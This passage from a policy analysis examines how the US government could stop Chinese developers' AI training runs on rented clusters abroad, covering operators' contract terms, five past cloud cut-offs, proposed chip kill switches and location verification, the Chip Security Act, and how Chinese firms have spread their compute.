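Tenants that reserve a large cluster often want "bare-metal" servers, which they control without the operator's software in between. Blocking the tenant's account on the operator's website may then have little effect on the servers. The operator can still switch off each server through a separate controller on its circuit board, regardless of what the tenant has installed. The operator also runs the network between the servers and can disconnect them, which stops a training run within seconds because the chips can no longer exchange results.

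Leased halls are the hardest case. The landlord has no account on the tenant's servers. It could disconnect the fiber-optic cables, but a training run would continue if its text were already on site, and an employee could carry the finished model out of the building. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes up 5.6 terabytes, which fits on a single large drive. Cutting the power would stop the run. But a data hall usually has two separate supplies, backed up by batteries and generators, so several engineers would have to cooperate, and a mistake could black out the hall next door. The landlord would also be breaking its main promise to the tenant, which is to keep the power on.

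Washington should therefore look for the company that runs the servers before it approaches the landlord. If Megaspeed or a similar company rents the hall and a Chinese developer rents the servers from it, an order to that company would be quicker and do less damage than one to the landlord.

### What the standard terms allow

The large American cloud companies' standard terms give them wide freedom to suspend customers. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, Amazon Web Services (AWS) can suspend a customer "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably decides that the customer's use could expose AWS to liability. A BIS order would easily meet that test. A suspended customer gets none of the service credits that AWS gives for poor service. AWS may terminate the agreement if the customer leaves a fixable problem unfixed for 30 days.

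Google Cloud's terms forbid customers to use the service in a way that "breaches, or causes the breach of, Export Control Laws", a clause ConductAtlas also records. Since September 2026, Google has been able to end an agreement immediately, without the usual 30 days to fix the problem, if it decides that a serious breach cannot be fixed (ConductAtlas, 2026). This fits rentals that are unlawful because of who the customer is, since a developer cannot fix a breach that comes from having a Chinese parent company.

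The terms can also give a tenant early warning. In its customer agreement, AWS promises to access a customer's content only to run the service or comply with the law or a binding government order, and to notify the customer of any such order unless the law or the order forbids it. If Washington demanded a tenant's files before ordering a suspension and did not require secrecy, AWS would have to tell the tenant, which would then have time to copy its checkpoints.

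A company that reserves thousands of accelerators normally negotiates its own confidential contract. A large tenant would try to limit the operator's right to suspend its account, perhaps by requiring a written order from a court or government. The published terms show roughly what an American operator asks for at the start of a negotiation, but they are a poor guide to what ByteDance signed.

### Ending a long lease

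After a suspension, the two sides can argue later about who pays for the idle time, but termination forces them to settle what they owe each other. Tan puts the length of Chinese reservations in Southeast Asia at five to seven years, so many leases signed in 2025 will run until 2030 or later.

By Tan's account, Tencent's deal with its Japanese provider was worth $1.2 billion for 15,000 B200s, or $80,000 a chip. If the deal lasts five years, that is $16,000 a chip each year. At the same price, a cluster of 36,000 B200s would bring a provider $576 million a year in revenue.

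If an operator ended such a lease three years early without a legal excuse, the tenant could normally claim the extra cost of renting elsewhere. If similar chips now cost $24,000 a year each, $8,000 more than under the lease, the claim would be $8,000 × 36,000 chips × 3 years, or $864 million. Many cloud contracts cap such claims, often at one year's fees, which would reduce this one to $576 million. If the tenant had paid six months in advance, it would also want most of that $288 million back.

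Disputes over prepayment can spread along a chain of middlemen. When Oracle left Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, it abandoned customers who had already paid for licenses. Distributors, integrators and end customers then sued each other, according to a Russian industry official quoted in The Record's *Russians will no longer be able to access Microsoft cloud services*. A reseller of accelerators would face the same kind of disputes if an operator blocked its whole allocation.

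The operator's best defense is a clause that excuses it when the law forbids performance. This can be an illegality clause or a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when events beyond its control prevent it from performing. The protection depends on which country's law the clause covers. A clause that names US export controls would protect an operator in Johor against its tenant, but if the clause refers only to "applicable law", the tenant could argue that no Malaysian law forbids the rental.

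Without a clear clause, the operator would have to rely on general contract law. English law, which companies in Asia often choose for large contracts, excuses a party if performance becomes illegal under the law of the contract or in the place where it must happen. Another government's ban may not be enough. In 1987 an English court ordered Bankers Trust, a New York bank, to pay a Libyan state bank $131 million from its London account, although President Reagan had frozen Libyan assets. The payment was due in London, where it was lawful. By the same reasoning, an American ban might not excuse an operator that had promised to run machines in Malaysia.

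Even a perfect clause protects the operator only against its tenant, not against its lenders. If the operator had borrowed $2 billion at 8 percent interest to buy its chips, and had to repay it in equal monthly installments over five years, it would owe about $41 million a month. Once the tenant stopped paying rent, the operator might have a few months before it defaulted. The lenders could then seize the chips and rent them to somebody else.

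Washington could make this easier by helping the operator find another customer. Compute is scarce enough that an American or Japanese company might take over much of a large cluster, though probably at a different price and after weeks of negotiation. An operator with such an offer would have far less reason to resist.

### Operators that answer to two governments

A third-country operator may also face orders from its own courts. Malaysia's government said in 2024 that it recognizes only sanctions imposed by the UN Security Council. A Chinese tenant could ask a Malaysian judge to order the operator to restore service while the dispute continued. If the judge agreed, the operator would have to choose between contempt of court at home and American penalties.

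Operators could also be sued in Chinese courts, because China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law lets Chinese companies sue anyone who harms them by carrying out a foreign government's discriminatory measures. An operator with offices or customers in China could lose property there, but one without them has little to fear unless a court elsewhere enforces the judgment.

A sensible operator would probably suspend the account, call the suspension temporary, apply to BIS for a license and wait. That limits the tenant's losses and keeps both governments talking to the operator. A written order would help, because the operator's managers need a document to show to judges and lenders. If they acted only on a telephone call from an American official, they would look as if they had broken the contract by choice.

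The conflict would be milder in some countries. Japan is a US ally with its own export controls, so its government might well support a cut-off of Tencent's cluster near Osaka, or order one itself.

### Five past cut-offs

No government has publicly ordered an operator to stop a large training run. The table lists five cases, from fastest to slowest, in which technology companies cut off customers for legal or political reasons.

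| Who lost access | Who decided | Time to cut-off | Who else it hit | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign users of two Anthropic models, 2026 | US Commerce Department | Hours after the order | American users | Access returned after 19 days |
| Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner, 2025 | Microsoft, because of EU sanctions | At most 10 days after the sanctions | No one reported | Microsoft restored service during a lawsuit |
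| An Israeli military unit, 2025 | Microsoft | 50 days after a press report | No one reported | No reported return |
| The prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, 2025 | Disputed, after US sanctions | Within about three months | No one reported | The court decided to replace Microsoft |
| Russian companies, 2024 | Microsoft, because of EU sanctions | About seven months after the sanctions | No one reported | Shutdowns began after delays |

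Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, June 12, 2026, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had approved a license requirement for the company's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, covering every foreign country and foreigners inside the United States. Axios' *Scoop* reported that officials had earlier failed to persuade Anthropic to hold the models back. Anthropic says it got a 90-minute ultimatum, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank.

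Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Anthropic withdrew both models within hours of the order. He considers it far from clear that using a model remotely counts as an export. Anthropic disagreed publicly with the order, but only after complying. An American cloud company would probably also comply first and argue later, even if its lawyers doubted BIS's authority.

The order worked quickly but imprecisely. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it shut out Americans too. Whether that was a mistake is disputed. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that officials wanted the models withdrawn from everyone and knew the order would do this. The government never published the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out, so outsiders cannot settle the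 question from its text.

The government allowed some American organizations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In the meantime, the company had trained a new filter that blocked the technique behind the government's complaint in more than 99 percent of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The two sides could settle quickly because Anthropic had a specific flaw to fix and could test the fix. A developer accused of exceeding a treaty's training cap would have no similar flaw to fix, and inspectors might need months to judge the accusation.

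The case concerned finished models that Anthropic had released only three days before the order. Customers could fall back on Anthropic's older models, and the company could survive the interruption. An operator told to expel a tenant that fills most of its data center would lose far more.

The European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy's refinery on July 18, 2025, because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns nearly half of the company. Microsoft then cut off its services to Nayara. ThePrint dates this to Monday, July 28, but the Delhi High Court was already hearing Nayara's complaint that day, so Microsoft may have acted earlier. Nayara's staff lost their email and company data and turned to an Indian provider, Rediff, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025).

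Nayara had paid for its licenses in full. It complained that Microsoft had acted on a "unilateral interpretation" of European sanctions, S&P Global reported, and it asked the court for an urgent order to restore service. Microsoft had restored service by July 30. Nayara described the outcome as a ruling in its favor, but Thyagarajan explains in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* that the judge only allowed the company to withdraw its petition, since service was back. The court never decided whether foreign sanctions excused Microsoft from an Indian contract.

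This is the closest of the five cases to a dispute over chips in Malaysia, because a foreign government's rules led a company to cut off a customer whose own country had not banned the service. The company restored access within days, during a lawsuit but without a court judgment. If the same thing happened to an operator in Johor, even a day of restored access would let the tenant copy a full checkpoint.

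On August 6, 2025, The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands. Microsoft announced a review on August 15 and disabled some of the unit's services on September 25, without an order from any government.

Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, told employees that Microsoft had not opened the customer's files. Reviewers instead used the company's own records, including accounts and messages, and found evidence that the customer had used AI services and storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft then disabled specified subscriptions but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. This was the most precise of the five cut-offs, probably because Microsoft spent weeks on it and dealt with a single known customer.

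The delay gave the unit time to move its data. It appears to have transferred as much as 8,000 terabytes out of the Netherlands within days of the press report, according to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. CBS News reported that, according to intelligence sources, the unit planned to move the data to AWS. *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) notes that Israeli military officials said they had backed up the data and lost no operational capability. The officials had an obvious reason to play down the damage, but the transfer makes their claim believable. 8,000 terabytes is nearly 180 times the size of the 45-terabyte checkpoint described earlier, so a developer who was warned could easily move one.

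President Trump sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, in February 2025. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had blocked Khan's email account. Microsoft (2025) told Danish media that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the official's "disconnection", but that it had never suspended its services to the court. The AP's report and Microsoft's statement can both be true if only Khan lost access.

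It remains unclear who disconnected him. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, would not discuss the circumstances, and the court declined to comment, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Microsoft later apologized to a British parliamentary committee for an inaccuracy in its evidence about the case, but maintained that the court decides its users' access, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*.

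Microsoft's lawyers reportedly concluded afterwards that the company only supplies a technical platform, and that customers must decide which employees may use it. An operator that took the same view of its resellers could pass an American order down to them and do nothing more. To prevent this, Washington's order would need to require the company that controls the machines to act itself.

Microsoft also lost a customer because of the cut-off. The International Criminal Court chose to replace Microsoft's software with openDesk, an open-source alternative, according to Scottish Legal News' *ICC to ditch Microsoft following US sanctions*. Other customers of an American cloud company would notice a cut-off in the same way, including those with no connection to China.

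In December 2023 the European Union banned the supply of certain management and design software to Russian companies, starting March 20, 2024. Microsoft wrote to customers that after that date they would lose the services and any data stored in them, according to BleepingComputer. The Russian news agency TASS listed more than 50 affected products, including Microsoft's Azure cloud. Individuals could keep their accounts.

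Microsoft then agreed to wait until the end of March, after talks with a Russian distributor. The distributor said the shutdowns began on the evening of July 18, 120 days after the original deadline, according to The Moscow Times' *Microsoft blocks Russian corporate clients from cloud services* (2024). The delay let customers save their data, and it did not do much harm to a policy meant to push Microsoft's products out of Russian business over time. In a treaty crisis, the same delay would give the rival enough time for two-thirds of the 179-day training run in the earlier example.

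BleepingComputer reported that many Russian organizations had also prepared a way around the ban by buying Microsoft subscriptions through foreign accounts. Microsoft could have blocked those subscriptions only by finding out who was behind them, and operators have the same problem with shell companies.

### How a training cluster differs

Microsoft was the operator in four of the five cases, and each customer it cut off accounted for at most a tiny part of its revenue. It also has a large legal department and staff on duty around the clock. A company like Aolani has far fewer of these resources and would be cutting off its main customer. The cases therefore suggest how fast an American operator might act, but they provide little evidence about third-country operators, which hold most of the known rentals.

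Oracle's cancellation of its $7 billion lease with Tencent is in some ways a better guide, because it involved rented chips on a large scale. Oracle apparently acted without a formal order. Neither company has explained what happened to the money or whether Tencent was already training on the chips, so the case doesn't show how quickly an operator can stop a training run.

Cutting off only the intended target should be easier with a training cluster than with a popular AI model. One tenant usually occupies the whole cluster, so the operator doesn't have to sort millions of users by nationality. The main risk is that the tenant also uses the cluster for other work. If ByteDance ran a chatbot for customers in Indonesia on part of a cluster, switching off every server would cut off those customers too. The operator could leave that part running if it knew which servers the chatbot used, but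 on bare-metal machines only the tenant may know.

A mistaken suspension would also do fairly little harm. If an operator stopped a cluster of 36,000 B200s for 19 days, the length of time Anthropic's models were unavailable, it would lose about $30 million in rent at $16,000 per chip per year. The tenant could restart from its last checkpoint and would finish about 19 days late, plus a few days to replace parts that failed when the servers were turned back on.

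A cutoff can be reversed only while the machines stand idle. Once the operator terminates the lease and rents the cluster to another customer, the original tenant has lost it, even if inspectors clear that tenant a week later. Washington would do better to order a suspension first and forbid the operator from renting the chips to anyone else until the inspectors report. The empty cluster would cost roughly $1.6 million a day, which few operators could afford for long. If the US government offered to cover that cost, the operator would lose one of its best reasons to refuse.

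## Disabling chips remotely

Some operators, especially Chinese-owned ones, would refuse to suspend a tenant even if Washington offered to cover their losses. Washington would then have to disable the accelerators remotely, through the companies that designed or assembled them.

People use "kill switch" for four different ways of disabling chips remotely. Withholding support works against any accelerator, but slowly. The other three depend on features that a company has to build into the accelerator beforehand, and most of the accelerators that Chinese developers rent today lack them.

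| Method | What must exist beforehand | Time to take effect | Who holds the key | Available for chips now installed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding updates, repairs and spare parts | Nothing | Months or years | Nvidia and the server makers | Yes |
| Refusing to renew a software license | A program that checks for a valid license | When the current license expires | The software's seller | Only for some optional software |
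| Offline licensing | Special circuits in every chip, and an office that issues permissions | Days or weeks | Whoever signs the permissions | No |
| Immediate stop command | A receiver in the chip, and a connection to it | Seconds | Whoever signs the command | No, according to Nvidia |

### Withholding updates, repairs and spare parts

Nvidia would stop sending the customer new drivers, firmware and security fixes, and the server maker would stop replacing broken boards. The US government could probably order both steps. Holland & Knight notes that the November remote-access rule covers software and technology associated with advanced chips. A supplier would therefore probably need a license to send updates to a data center above the rule's threshold.

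Without spare parts, the cluster would shrink very slowly. Meta's engineers recorded 220 faults in accelerators or their memory during 54 days of training Llama 3, a model released in 2024, on 16,384 H100s. If each fault had ruined one chip, the cluster would have lost about 9 percent of its chips in a year. At that rate, a cluster of 36,000 B200s with no spare parts from the first day would finish the earlier example's 179-day run about four days late. If each fault put a whole eight-chip server out of use, the delay would be about six weeks.

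Losing access to software updates would matter even less during a single training run, because developers avoid changing their software halfway through. After a few years, though, new training programs might need newer drivers, and the cluster would have accumulated unpatched security flaws.

Withdrawing support does more damage to chipmaking machines, which engineers have to service constantly. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the Match Act, a bill on chipmaking equipment, would require companies such as ASML to get American permission before servicing restricted machines. An earlier version would have banned the servicing outright.

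### Refusing to renew a software license

A program that checks for a valid license typically contacts a license server when it starts and at intervals afterwards. If the server doesn't confirm that the customer's subscription is current, the program slows down, loses features or stops. Nvidia's vGPU software, which divides a chip among several virtual machines, works this way. Large training runs use whole chips, and the ordinary drivers for those normally don't check for a license.

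Nvidia's refusal to renew a subscription could also take years to have an effect. If an operator bought a five-year subscription in 2026, it would run until 2031. To act sooner, Nvidia would have to cancel a subscription that the operator had already paid for, and it might face a lawsuit like the one Nayara Energy brought against Microsoft.

### Chips that need a fresh permission

Offline licensing moves the check into the chip. The chip has a limited allowance of use and needs a new signed permission before the allowance runs out. Only the holder of a secret digital key can produce a valid signature, which anyone with the matching public key can check.

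1. The chip generates a random number, so that a permission issued earlier or for another chip will not fit.
2. The owner sends that number to the licensing office.
3. If the office approves, it signs a permission containing the number and a new allowance.
4. The owner delivers the permission to the chip. It is a short piece of data, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection, which is why engineers call the method "offline".
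5. The chip checks the signature against a public key fixed in its circuits and adds the allowance.
6. The allowance falls as the chip works. At zero, the chip stops or slows down.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 such mechanisms, describes a detailed design by James Petrie. Petrie's design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling circuits that the chip needs. A block takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari suspects that blocks with proper protection against physical attack would have to be larger.

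Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, describe a version in which a chip slows to 1 percent of its normal speed when its license expires. The 89 days of work left in the earlier example would then take 24 years. RAND compares this to Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to unlock features already in their Intel processors. The comparison shows that companies will buy hardware with licensed functions, though Intel didn't have to worry about a hostile government trying to unlock them.

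How quickly offline licensing can disable a chip depends on how long each permission lasts. If permissions last 30 days, a chip could keep working for up to 30 days after the licensing office refuses to renew its permission, and the tenant could use that time to copy its checkpoints. Weekly permissions would shorten the wait, but a week-long breakdown at the licensing office could then stop every licensed chip in the world, including those used by American companies.

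The office could belong to Nvidia, to BIS or to several governments together. Petrie and colleagues propose requiring approval from all or a majority of a chosen group of governments. Ansari writes that this could reduce any one government's control over the off-switch, but only majority approval would do so. If every government had to approve, any one of them could stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign. If a majority were enough, Washington would need other governments to join its refusal. Requiring unanimous approval would therefore suit officials who wanted to be able to act alone in a crisis, but not negotiators who wanted a neutral safeguard.

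### A command that stops a chip at once

Most people probably imagine a "kill switch" as an immediate stop command. An official would sign a message listing the chips to stop, a server would send it, and each chip would check the signature and halt within seconds. The manufacturer would have to build a receiver into the chip's firmware or circuits, and the chip would need a connection to the sender.

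A remote shutdown command has to reach the chip over a network, so it works poorly against an uncooperative operator, who runs the building's network and can block the command. Offline licensing works more slowly but avoids this weakness, because a chip that receives no new license eventually stops working.

Another proposal, known as region locking, would disable a chip if nobody could verify its location. This might deter smugglers, but it would not affect a rented cluster in Johor, because the chips there are at the location listed on their export papers.

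### Knowing which chips to disable

Before disabling a cluster, Washington would need a list of the chips in it. Remote attestation, in which a chip provides a signed report of its state, including its identity and firmware, could help compile that list.

Nvidia offers attestation through Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for data centers. A program on the customer's server collects measurements from each chip, and the chip signs them with a certificate linked to its built-in root of trust. Nvidia's attestation service then compares the measurements with expected values and returns a pass or fail. These checks run daily or on demand. A pass shows that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware or configuration, but not who is renting the chip or what model they are training.

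Ansari writes that Nvidia's confidential computing, the security technology behind this service, does not yet support work spread over several chips. That may be out of date, since Intel's *GPU Attestation* lists support for checking several H100s or B200s together. But checking the chips in one server is much easier than proving what thousands of chips did during a training run.

Location verification adds a measurement of time. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that a "landmark server" at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with its signed identity. The signal cannot travel faster than light, about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so the time t between question and answer, in milliseconds, limits the distance:

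greatest possible distance in kilometers = 300 × t ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 3 milliseconds, the chip is at most 450 kilometers away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, because even light would need 17 milliseconds for the round trip. Slow networks make a chip look farther away than it is, so a slow reply does not show that someone has smuggled the chip to China.

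Researchers have demonstrated the method with H100s. Brass and Aarne, whose study Ansari summarizes, estimate that a network of several dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

With location checks, Washington would know which chips are in a particular building, but it would still have to find out who rents them. For a reserved cluster, the operator's license application under the November rule might identify the tenant, and the list of chips that tenant uses would stay accurate for years. On a shared cloud service, ByteDance might use a chip in the morning and an Indonesian bank might use it in the afternoon, so disabling it could cut off the wrong customer.

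### How ready the technology is

Ansari rates each mechanism on a four-step scale, using published descriptions rather than tests. Where sources disagree, he adopts the more cautious assessment.

| Rating | Meaning | Relevant mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Operators' control of accounts, export controls, physical inspection |
| Near-term | Needs engineering work but no basic research | Location checks by software, attestation using existing commercial features |
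| Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype | Hardware off-switches, remote disablement, attestation that can withstand a hostile state |
| Speculative | A concept with no clear path to a product | Training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval |

Remote disablement gets a second, lower rating of "speculative" for its political prospects because many governments would refuse to let a foreign power switch off their computers. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues included hardware-based remote enforcement among their policy ideas, but according to Ansari, they called it "highly speculative".

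Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and another four years for these to become widespread. If development began in January 2027, the mechanisms would become widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Accelerators already in data centers would never get the new circuits.

Installed chips have some of the components that a remote shutoff would need. An H100 ships with cryptographic keys, checks that its firmware carries a valid signature before starting, and has counters that record the operations it performs. RAND suggests adapting those counters to enforce a license, but engineers designed them for debugging, so they would offer little protection against a hostile owner. Nvidia could perhaps write new firmware that required a license, but an operator that had already refused to suspend its tenant would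 have no reason to install it.

In a treaty crisis in the next few years, Washington could withhold support and learn more about where chips are, but it has no publicly known way to switch off a cluster against its operator's will.

### The dispute between Nvidia and Beijing

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, its chip for the Chinese market. A backdoor is a hidden way to enter or control a device. The regulator published no technical evidence, but it pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips. It also said that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

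Nvidia denied the allegation. In August it published a broader statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which says that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Export Compliance Daily reported the statement in *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). The statement was also aimed at Washington, where some policymakers wanted to require such controls.

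Neither side has proved its case. Nobody outside Nvidia can easily show that a chip with tens of billions of transistors has no hidden function. But discovering one would ruin Nvidia's business abroad, and Chinese laboratories have had plenty of its chips to examine. If they had found an off-switch, Beijing would have had a strong reason to announce it, although an intelligence agency might have preferred to keep it secret.

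The dispute resumed when Nvidia introduced its location software in December 2025. Chinese regulators reportedly asked whether the software could serve as a monitoring tool, according to Evertiq's *Nvidia pilots chip tracking software amid rising smuggling concerns* (2025). TechRound reported Nvidia's reply that its servers can't send anything back to a chip or switch one off. That is consistent with Nvidia's published design for Fleet Intelligence, in which the program on the customer's server is read-only and anyone can inspect its source code.

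### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's location software

Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop chip smuggling. Rep. Huizenga's office reports in *UNANIMOUS* that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. The committee's version would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require some "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad.

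The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible chip security mechanisms, so Commerce might accept a signed statement about where the chips are. The office expected the work to require ten more BIS employees and cost $12 million through 2031.

The bill does not provide for a kill switch. According to a summary by FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the bill, the required mechanisms must not affect how the chips function (*Action Alert*, 2026). A kill switch would, so Commerce could not require one under that wording.

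Commerce could demand stronger mechanisms later, but that might take years. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's text allows two years for an assessment and up to two more for a requirement. If the bill became law in December 2026, stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory until the end of 2030. Rehman says she has no legal training, but she quotes the relevant passages, and they support her reading.

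The committee's text also required Commerce to make companies report when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was where it should be, or when there was evidence of tampering. A June amendment by Representative Bill Huizenga, the bill's House sponsor, said only that Commerce's rule "may include" such reporting (House Rules Committee, 2026). Without those reports, BIS would have a weaker basis for deciding which chips had disappeared.

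The bill was close to passing in early December 2026. The Senate had included it in its version of the annual defense bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), though the Trump administration had not endorsed it as of November 11. Eastland reported that on December 3 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee approved including it in the final version, the last approval it needed from lawmakers in those negotiations. Both chambers still had to pass that version, which seemed likely because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for about half a century.

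On November 30, before Congress acted, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out accelerators) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. BIS auditors could then check the identity and location of their chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reported that Nvidia will also inspect some sites in person but had not specified any penalty for companies that refuse.

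Aolani would presumably have to comply, while Oracle, an American company, would not. Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 accelerators so far. Even if all were B200s, they would be only about 1 percent of the world's AI compute. Attestation works on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips but not on the H100, so it would not cover the machines that ByteDance already rents from Aolani.

The announcement weakens the industry's claim that tracking cannot work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, had warned that the bill's mechanisms were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", as quoted in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). But Nvidia had privately told one of the bill's sponsors that tracking was technically doable, according to an MIT Technology Review report relayed by Newsroom America. Ansari's April rating of software location checks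 as "near-term" may already be too cautious, at least for operators that cooperate.

### Whether to build an off-switch

The case for building a way to disable chips remotely is that it would give Washington a credible and reversible response. A threat to cut off a cluster is weak if it depends on a data center manager in Johor who might side with the tenant. If the chips needed a new permission every month, Washington could withhold it, even from a Chinese-owned facility. It could restore the chips just as easily if inspectors cleared the developer, because the operator would not have rented them to anyone else in the meantime.

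A remote off switch might also make Washington more willing to export chips. The original *Chip Security Act* text (2025) from Rep. Huizenga's office argues that security mechanisms could lead to looser controls and larger shipments to more countries. That argument is about detecting smuggling, but it applies at least as well to chips that Washington could disable later.

Nvidia mainly objects that hackers could exploit an off-switch. Anyone who stole the signing key or broke into the licensing office might be able to stop thousands of data centers. Nvidia compares the switch to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption device with built-in access for the US government. Researchers found serious flaws in that chip. Nvidia also points out that its processors are inside CT scanners and air-traffic radar systems.

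Supporters can answer some of these objections. A law could limit the switch to the accelerators used in large AI clusters and leave medical scanners alone. Several organizations could each hold part of the signing key, so that a thief couldn't use the switch with only one part. Chips that slowed down instead of stopping would do less harm if the switch were triggered by accident. Nvidia's complaint about "secret" backdoors also applies less to a system that the government announces and buyers accept in their contracts. But these measures don't remove the danger of putting so many computers under one authority, and careful engineers could still make mistakes.

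A hostile government that has the chips might also try to disable the protection. Ansari argues that the circuits don't have to be tamper-proof, because attacking thousands of chips one at a time would cost too much, and inspectors could look for evidence of tampering. He is more worried that someone could insert a flaw during design or manufacture that would affect every chip. His standard makes sense if inspectors can visit the site, but it gives less assurance during a treaty crisis, when Beijing may have stopped admitting them.

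Winning buyers' trust may be a harder problem than security. A Malaysian operator would pay billions of dollars for machines that a foreign government could shut down during a dispute that didn't involve Malaysia. Ansari contrasts this power with that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities with their governments' consent and can't shut down a reactor remotely. Sharing control among several governments would reassure some buyers but would also make shutdowns slower and less certain for Washington.

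Distrustful buyers might turn to Chinese suppliers. The former congressman who wrote the Townhall article voted in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of those rules. He expects new chip mandates to have a similar effect and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

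The comparison is a fair warning, but buyers of accelerators have fewer alternatives for now because Huawei has little to export. That may change by the early 2030s, the earliest that chips with an off-switch could be common. If it does, Washington could disable only the part of the world's compute that still ran on American chips, and developers planning to break a treaty would have good reason to use other chips.

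## How Chinese firms have hedged

Chinese firms have taken several steps that would soften a cut-off, but they took most of them because Washington has banned exports of the most advanced American accelerators to China since 2022, and they needed computing power from elsewhere. These steps are not necessarily preparation for further American restrictions, though press reports often describe them that way. A firm that rented B200s in Malaysia because it could not buy them at home may have no plan for losing them.

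### Renting from third-country operators

Chinese firms trained more of their models abroad after April 2025, when Washington restricted sales of the H20. They usually rented from non-Chinese operators, according to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba and ByteDance Move AI Training To Southeast Asia* (2025), which summarizes a Financial Times report. The timing suggests that they wanted chips they could no longer buy. There is little sign that they chose third-country operators over American ones to protect themselves against Washington. Tencent signed its largest known lease with Oracle, an unlikely choice for a firm worried mainly about an American cut-off.

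The choice gives some protection anyway. When Oracle cancelled that lease, Tencent still had the chips it rents near Osaka from a Japanese provider.

Washington can get around this protection by stopping the supply of chips. Nvidia's halt to server shipments after the November rule put about $500 million of credit for Aolani's planned cluster in doubt, and ByteDance may leave the project, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*. The halt hurt ByteDance's future capacity without anyone having to suspend an account, but the H100s it already rented from Aolani kept running.

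### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based supplier of computing power to Chinese companies, has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. According to ChinaTalk, the Commerce and Justice Departments have confirmed a criminal investigation of the company. People familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal, in a report that Hindustan Times republished, that Megaspeed had arranged for billions of dollars' worth of chips to go to China. Megaspeed denies illegally diverting any chips.

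An Alibaba subsidiary helped finance Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company linked to Megaspeed, according to Singapore business filings described in *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. A firm that finances its supplier may get priority access to scarce chips, and some influence over the supplier if Washington presses it to drop the firm. The reported filings don't show whether Alibaba sought either advantage or rented anything from Speedmatrix.

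The Commerce Department issued its rule limiting remote access on November 16, 2026, after months of work.

The Commerce Department has still not put Megaspeed on the Entity List, and Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has faced criticism for this. Suspicion of one supplier helped bring restrictions on every large Chinese tenant, so a tenant could not have avoided them by renting from another supplier.

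### Spreading capacity over several countries

Chinese firms rent compute or have tried to build clusters in Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Japan, and some are looking at Europe, according to Tom's Hardware. A firm with clusters in two countries might keep access to one of them if only one host government supported a cut-off. No published report gives this as the motive for using several countries. Firms may simply have gone wherever they could find chips and electricity.

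Chinese firms' overseas compute is also less spread out than a list of host countries suggests. Nearly all the overseas compute that Epoch AI links to Chinese tenants is in Johor, and most of the rest is at an Oracle site on Batam, ChinaTalk notes. The main alternative to Johor therefore belongs to an American company.

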